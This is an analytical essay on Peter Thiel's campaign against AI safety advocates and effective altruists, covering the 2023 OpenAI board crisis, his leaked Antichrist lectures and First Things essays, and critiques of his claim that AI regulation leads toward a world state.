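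Most of the direct testimony supports Mowshowitz's account of what set off the dismissal. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati as interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had himself called for slower AI development, so he had no obvious reason to play down safety. OpenAI's new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the company announced in March 2024 that the cause had been a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. This evidence is limited because outsiders have only the company's summary. WilmerHale produced no written report, as Farrow explained in Decoder's podcast interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Toner told the court in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, according to Fortune (2026).

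But "nothing to do with" safety is too strong. Three of the reported deceptions were about safety reviews, and the directors cared about honesty partly because of what OpenAI was building. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight had grown at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever had told the outside directors that he did not think Altman should have his "finger on the button" for human-level AI, according to *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Slashdot's summary of an article in The Atlantic. Mowshowitz partly concedes the point, writing that Altman's conduct left the board no choice as the stakes got higher.

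The two readings are fairly compatible. A more truthful chief executive could probably have released products just as fast and kept his job, since the reported complaints are mostly about deception and mistreatment, with little about speed. A board unworried about AI might have tolerated the same untruths for longer. The dispute matters for judging Thiel because he had warned about a movement with a plan, and a board can demand honest safety reports without belonging to one.

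A board controlled by ideologues might have dismissed Altman, but so might a board that had simply stopped believing him. If both were about equally likely to do so, the dismissal alone, even so soon after Thiel's warning, is no evidence that he was right about the board. Only details such as who started the effort and what they complained about can separate the two explanations, and these mostly count against Thiel's. The warning also seems more significant in hindsight. Hagey opened her account with the dinner because of what followed, and a similar warning to a chief executive who kept his job would probably never have been reported in a newspaper.

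Mowshowitz suggests that warnings like Thiel's may have helped cause the crisis. In his view, fear of a safety faction led Altman to lie to the board and try to push Toner out, which became one of the grounds for removing him. The November dinner came too late to have this effect, since the campaign against Toner was already under way. But Altman's circle did share the fear. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that OpenAI executives discussed, in a chat channel that included Sutskever, how to rid the company of its links to effective altruism. It is unclear how much Thiel contributed to that fear.

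After Altman's return, the safety staff lost influence. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team for controlling AI smarter than humans, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever later testified that he left because he had a "big new vision" better suited to a new company. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Mowshowitz calls the departures a purge. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May.

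## The Antichrist lectures and the charge of serving a world state

Thiel ended his Oxford speech by linking world government to the Antichrist. In February 2024 he told Tyler Cowen that anyone listing existential risks should include "a one-world totalitarian government", which he found at least as scary as the others. He developed these remarks into a theory in interviews that year, then in private lectures in San Francisco, Paris and Rome, and in two essays.

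### How fear could bring a dictator to power

Thiel starts from two old stories, one by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and one by the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charming leader takes over the world. Neither story explains why people submit to him. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Thiel said that nuclear weapons had since given people a reason. A modern Antichrist, he said, "comes to power by constantly talking about Armageddon" and offers a world government as the only protection.

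Cowen thought a collapse into disorder was more likely, since no power manages to rule even the Middle East. Thiel replied that he might have agreed just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But he said people got the Patriot Act and close tracking of their money instead of constant terrorism.

He also told Cowen that effective altruists who want to stop large language models are "doing what the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wants". He explained why to Joe Rogan that August, in a passage transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. He said AI would probably strengthen the party's control, but if there was a 20 per cent chance that it would weaken it, the party might find that risk too high and slow AI development. Thiel said he was not at all sure of this, and he wondered whether China was even competitive in AI. Chinese companies now make the best openly released models, so the party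 has not stopped them.

Thiel's best-known remark about effective altruism comes from a two-part interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, recorded on 8 October 2024. Robinson had quoted René Girard, the French thinker who most influenced Thiel, on an Antichrist who boasts of delivering the peace that Christianity only promised. Thiel answered that the Antichrist probably "presents as a great humanitarian", as "an extremely great philanthropist, as an effective altruist". He was describing a disguise the Antichrist would adopt, and did not identify effective altruists with the Antichrist. He added that such causes are not simply anti-Christian and go wrong when people combine them too closely with state power.

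In the same interview, Thiel said people should worry far more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon "because no one's worried about it". Effective altruists also favour neglected problems, but they consider a problem's size too, which can't be judged from neglect alone. The danger is also less neglected than he thinks. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat" for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Nick Bostrom co-edited.

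### What Thiel said in San Francisco

Thiel gave four lectures of about two hours each at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club between 15 September and 6 October 2025. The ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit, hosted them. The event was off the record, and The Advocate reported that one man who put his notes online could not attend the remaining lectures. Recordings leaked anyway, and The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) made the lectures national news. Reuters, The Guardian and Reason also obtained recordings or transcripts, so Thiel's words in the lectures are much better documented than his warning to Altman.

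In the opening lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reports that he added, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he described people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg as "the legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

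Thiel is wrong that Yudkowsky wants to stop "all science." Yudkowsky wants to halt one technology, advanced AI, and has urged faster work on another, the biological enhancement of human intelligence. Thiel doesn't mention effective altruism in any of these lines. He was attacking people who warn of catastrophe, a group that includes many effective altruists.

Thiel also saw early signs of a world state in areas unrelated to AI. In the third lecture, he listed "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of an Antichrist-like system and complained that hiding one's money had become difficult.

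In 2012 Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge, whose members promise to give most of their wealth to charity. Dastin (2025), in *Peter Thiel in talk on ‘Antichrist’*, reported for Reuters that Thiel had urged Musk to quit, warning that the money would go "to left-wing nonprofits that will be chosen by Bill Gates". Thiel had looked up Musk's chance of dying within a year and calculated that staying in the pledge amounted to giving Gates $1.4 billion. According to Thiel, Musk took the warning seriously and asked whether he was supposed to leave the money to his children instead.

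The calculation is flawed because signatories choose their own causes and Gates has no claim on the money. The story also has little to do with effective altruism, since the pledge does not ask signatories to give effectively. It does show what Thiel thinks large fortunes are for. He told the audience that such fortunes could help resist an Antichrist if tax and sanctions authorities did not seize them first.

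### The argument in steps

Thiel has not set the argument out formally. Its religious and secular versions run roughly like this:

| | Religious version | Secular version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The Antichrist will promise peace and safety and create a stagnant world state | Totalitarian governments often gain power by promising protection from a great threat |
| How to recognise the danger | AI is the only technology likely to end stagnation, so the Antichrist will try to slow and regulate it | Look for people who demand costly action against a threat that is not really so great |
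| Application | Effective altruists want to slow and regulate AI in the name of safety | AI safety advocates exaggerate the threat, and regulation would cost a great deal of growth |
| Conclusion | Effective altruists are the Antichrist | AI safety fits the pattern of a movement towards tyranny |

The religious conclusion doesn't follow, even if all the premises above are true. The Antichrist and effective altruists could both want to regulate AI without being the same thing, just as a burglar and the neighbour who feeds the cat could both want to know when a house will be empty. At most, the premises give reason to look more closely at everyone who wants AI regulated, including effective altruists and now a good part of the public.

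The secular version is more careful, but it depends on the threat being exaggerated, and Thiel's own statements undermine that claim. In the first part of the Hoover Institution interview, he said of existential risks that "there's some truth to all of them", and he repeated what he had told Rogan, that effective altruists were winning the argument about AI. If they are right about the danger, one would expect honest people to demand action that involves sacrifices. His comparison of AI with the early internet would support the charge of exaggeration, but AI has since become more significant than that comparison implies.

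The "legionnaires" claim is weaker and more defensible, because a legionnaire can serve an emperor without knowing his plans. To call Yudkowsky one, Thiel needs to show only that fear of catastrophe creates a demand for global control, that global control tends to become tyranny, and that people who warn about AI add to that demand. Evidence can count for or against these causal claims. Even if all three are true, he would still have to show that the added risk of tyranny outweighs the reduced risk from AI.

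### Does fear lead to world government?

The first claim has some historical support. *Reason* compares Thiel's view with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew in emergencies. The Patriot Act fits this pattern. But in such cases a national government gains power over its own citizens, whereas Thiel's argument requires national governments to give power to a world body. Frightened governments are often less willing to do that. Early in the Covid pandemic, many closed their borders and competed for supplies.

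Nuclear weapons are the best test, since they frightened the world more than any earlier technology and many serious people called for a world government, but none was formed. Thiel told Rogan that India's 1974 bomb test made it clear that a country with reactors could build weapons. Governments could then have limited nuclear power to a few countries or set up a world authority to control it, but in his account they instead regulated new plants until they were too expensive to build. If he is right, fear of nuclear weapons led to stagnation without a world state.

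Yudkowsky's proposal is the best evidence that AI could be different. In a 2023 essay in Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every advanced chip sold and, if necessary, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He and Nate Soares argued for a treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the day after Thiel's opening lecture. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and would also ban research into more efficient AI.

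The treaty would not create a world government in the ordinary sense. There would be no world parliament, tax or army, and members would go on governing themselves in everything else. It resembles the arms-control treaties under which inspectors visit nuclear sites, but it goes further than most of them because its members would be ready to use force against countries that had never signed. It would also have to grow stricter. Yudkowsky wants the limit on computing power to fall as training methods improve, since smaller clusters would become dangerous. Thiel told Robinson that stopping people from programming AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Tracking chips is far less intrusive than that, but lowering the limit would move the treaty in that direction.

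Thiel uses "one-world state" in a much wider sense. He told Ross Douthat in 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration in effect regulates medicines for the whole world, because other countries defer to it. If that counts as global control, Yudkowsky's treaty certainly does. But then the second claim, that global control becomes tyranny, looks much weaker, since the agency may have delayed useful drugs but has not become a tyranny. The argument seems stronger than it is because Thiel uses "world government" to mean a regulator when he describes his opponents, but a dictatorship when he describes the danger.

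Most of what governments have discussed is far milder than Yudkowsky's treaty. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign. Guterres's request does point the way Thiel predicted, but nearly four years after ChatGPT made fear of AI a mass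 concern, that fear had produced a voluntary declaration.

### Would global control become tyranny?

Thiel argues well that a true world state would be dangerous. He told the Hoover Institution that it would be "like East Germany with no escape". People could not move away from bad laws or high taxes, and no outside power could restrain the rulers. Robinson raised the view of Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, that a large government could be safe if it followed Christian ethics and left each problem to the smallest body able to solve it. Thiel replied that problems such as climate change and nuclear weapons would always centralize power.

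He also holds that nobody could reverse a totalitarian world government once it existed. That would make it comparable to extinction, and many people who work on existential risk agree. But he told Robinson, based on his reading of the Bible, that the world state might fail, that "the AI still goes mad" and that Armageddon might follow anyway. This is a fair warning to supporters of a treaty, who could give up some freedom and still not be safe. It also suggests that the world state would not last, which is not fully consistent with his claim that nobody could reverse it.

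A more serious gap in Thiel's argument is that AI could itself create the power he fears. He came close to saying so in the interview with Cowen, where he asked why one could not say that "AI is communist" and worried that its very large returns to scale would centralise power. A government or company with a large enough lead in AI might not need fear to make people obey. In that case, slowing AI or spreading control of it could make a world dictatorship less likely, and some of the people he calls legionnaires would be helping to prevent one.

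### Objections from Christians

Thiel calls "peace and safety" the slogan of the Antichrist and cites 1 Thessalonians 5:3. In that verse, Paul warns that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". He doesn't mention the Antichrist there, and Christians usually take him to mean people who feel secure and don't expect the end. Some compare the verse with Jeremiah 6:14, which is about false prophets who promised peace when disaster was near. On that reading, the verse fits people who say AI is nothing to worry about better than it fits Yudkowsky, who has predicted sudden destruction for years.

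Yudkowsky responded in The Washington Post that he understood authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's view of AI regulation compatible with conventional Christian belief, according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize’*. This response counters the religious version of Thiel's argument but not the secular one. Jay Kim, a Bay Area pastor, told The Wall Street Journal that the New Testament writers put very little effort into getting Christians to identify the Antichrist. He called the search "a pretty futile endeavor", according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*.

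In March 2026 Thiel took the lectures to Rome, where they drew criticism from Catholics. Their contents stayed private, so the critics mostly responded to what he had said before. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) quotes Avvenire, the Italian bishops' newspaper, as saying that his Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Avvenire also accused him of wanting to replace democracy with a "superplutocracy" of the very rich. Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, described Thiel's ideas as a radicalised form of Western individualism and competition. According to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, he also compared the Rome plan to a "theological regime change". The theologian Massimo Faggioli told RTÉ that Thiel's thinking replaces the divine with technology.

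Faggioli's objection is the hardest for a Christian to dismiss, because the Antichrist is traditionally a false saviour and some AI developers speak of their work as a kind of salvation. The objection is less fair to Thiel himself, who told Robinson that hopes of a godlike machine were partly "futuristic transhumanist nonsense".

### The essays in First Things

Thiel has also published two essays on the Antichrist, written with Sam Wolfe, in the conservative religious magazine First Things. They are more literary than the lectures and contain very little about AI. *Voyages to the End of the World*, from November 2025, discusses Antichrist figures in Francis Bacon, *Gulliver's Travels*, the comic *Watchmen* and the manga *One Piece*. It lists AI with climate change and bioweapons among fears that have spread since the 1980s. Not all of its Antichrists are Luddites. Bacon's has submarines and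 planes, and the one in *Watchmen* is a billionaire who fakes an alien invasion to frighten the world into unity. The world government in *One Piece*, which suppresses old technology and orders a scientist's execution, is closest to the lectures' Antichrist.

The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared in First Things in the summer of 2026. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed the end times had come and saw a type of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to share one ethic. They mention AI once, among the "existential dangers" that young people understand and fear. Neither essay names Yudkowsky or effective altruism.

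Some reporters have attributed ideas from the lectures to the essays. In the Fortune article *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that the second essay portrays the Antichrist as a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes", and he treated the legionnaire as central to Thiel's framework. The essay doesn't use the word "legionnaire" or discuss regulating technology. The lectures do support much of Lichtenberg's account, but Thiel's case in print is vaguer and more cautious than the one he made in private.

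### Self-interest and sympathy

Lichtenberg also calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". The magazine Arc summed up the lectures as the view that the Antichrist is anyone who opposes people like Thiel. Thiel clearly has a financial interest in the argument, since he has money in AI and in Palantir, which sells to governments, and he complained about taxes in the lectures. But a self-interested argument can still be sound, and parts of this one are inconvenient for him. He named the United States as a natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the force that holds it back. According to The Nerd Reich, he also conceded that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted" by the system he was attacking.

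Lichtenberg's better objection is that the theory closes the debate. If regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody needs to ask whether a particular rule is good. Thiel's sympathisers avoid this problem by taking him less literally. *Reason* called the lectures "surprisingly libertarian", read them as a warning about emergency powers in biblical language, and approved of Thiel's refusal to offer a formula for resisting the Antichrist. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, treats the figure as a rough model that people can use to build intuitions and then improve. He concludes that anything set up to hold back disaster, including a safety regime, can itself become a tyranny. Lonsdale is a friend of Thiel's and co-founded Palantir with him, and his main reason for listening is Thiel's record as an investor, which has little bearing on theology. Even so, many AI safety researchers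 could accept his version.

Thiel has made at least one practical suggestion that fits this milder reading. He told the Hoover Institution that countries should negotiate trade treaties, but always through "people who don't believe in free trade", because believers neglect the details. He did not extend the advice to AI, but an AI treaty would probably have narrower powers and clearer terms for withdrawal if its drafters included people who fear world government as well as those who fear AI.
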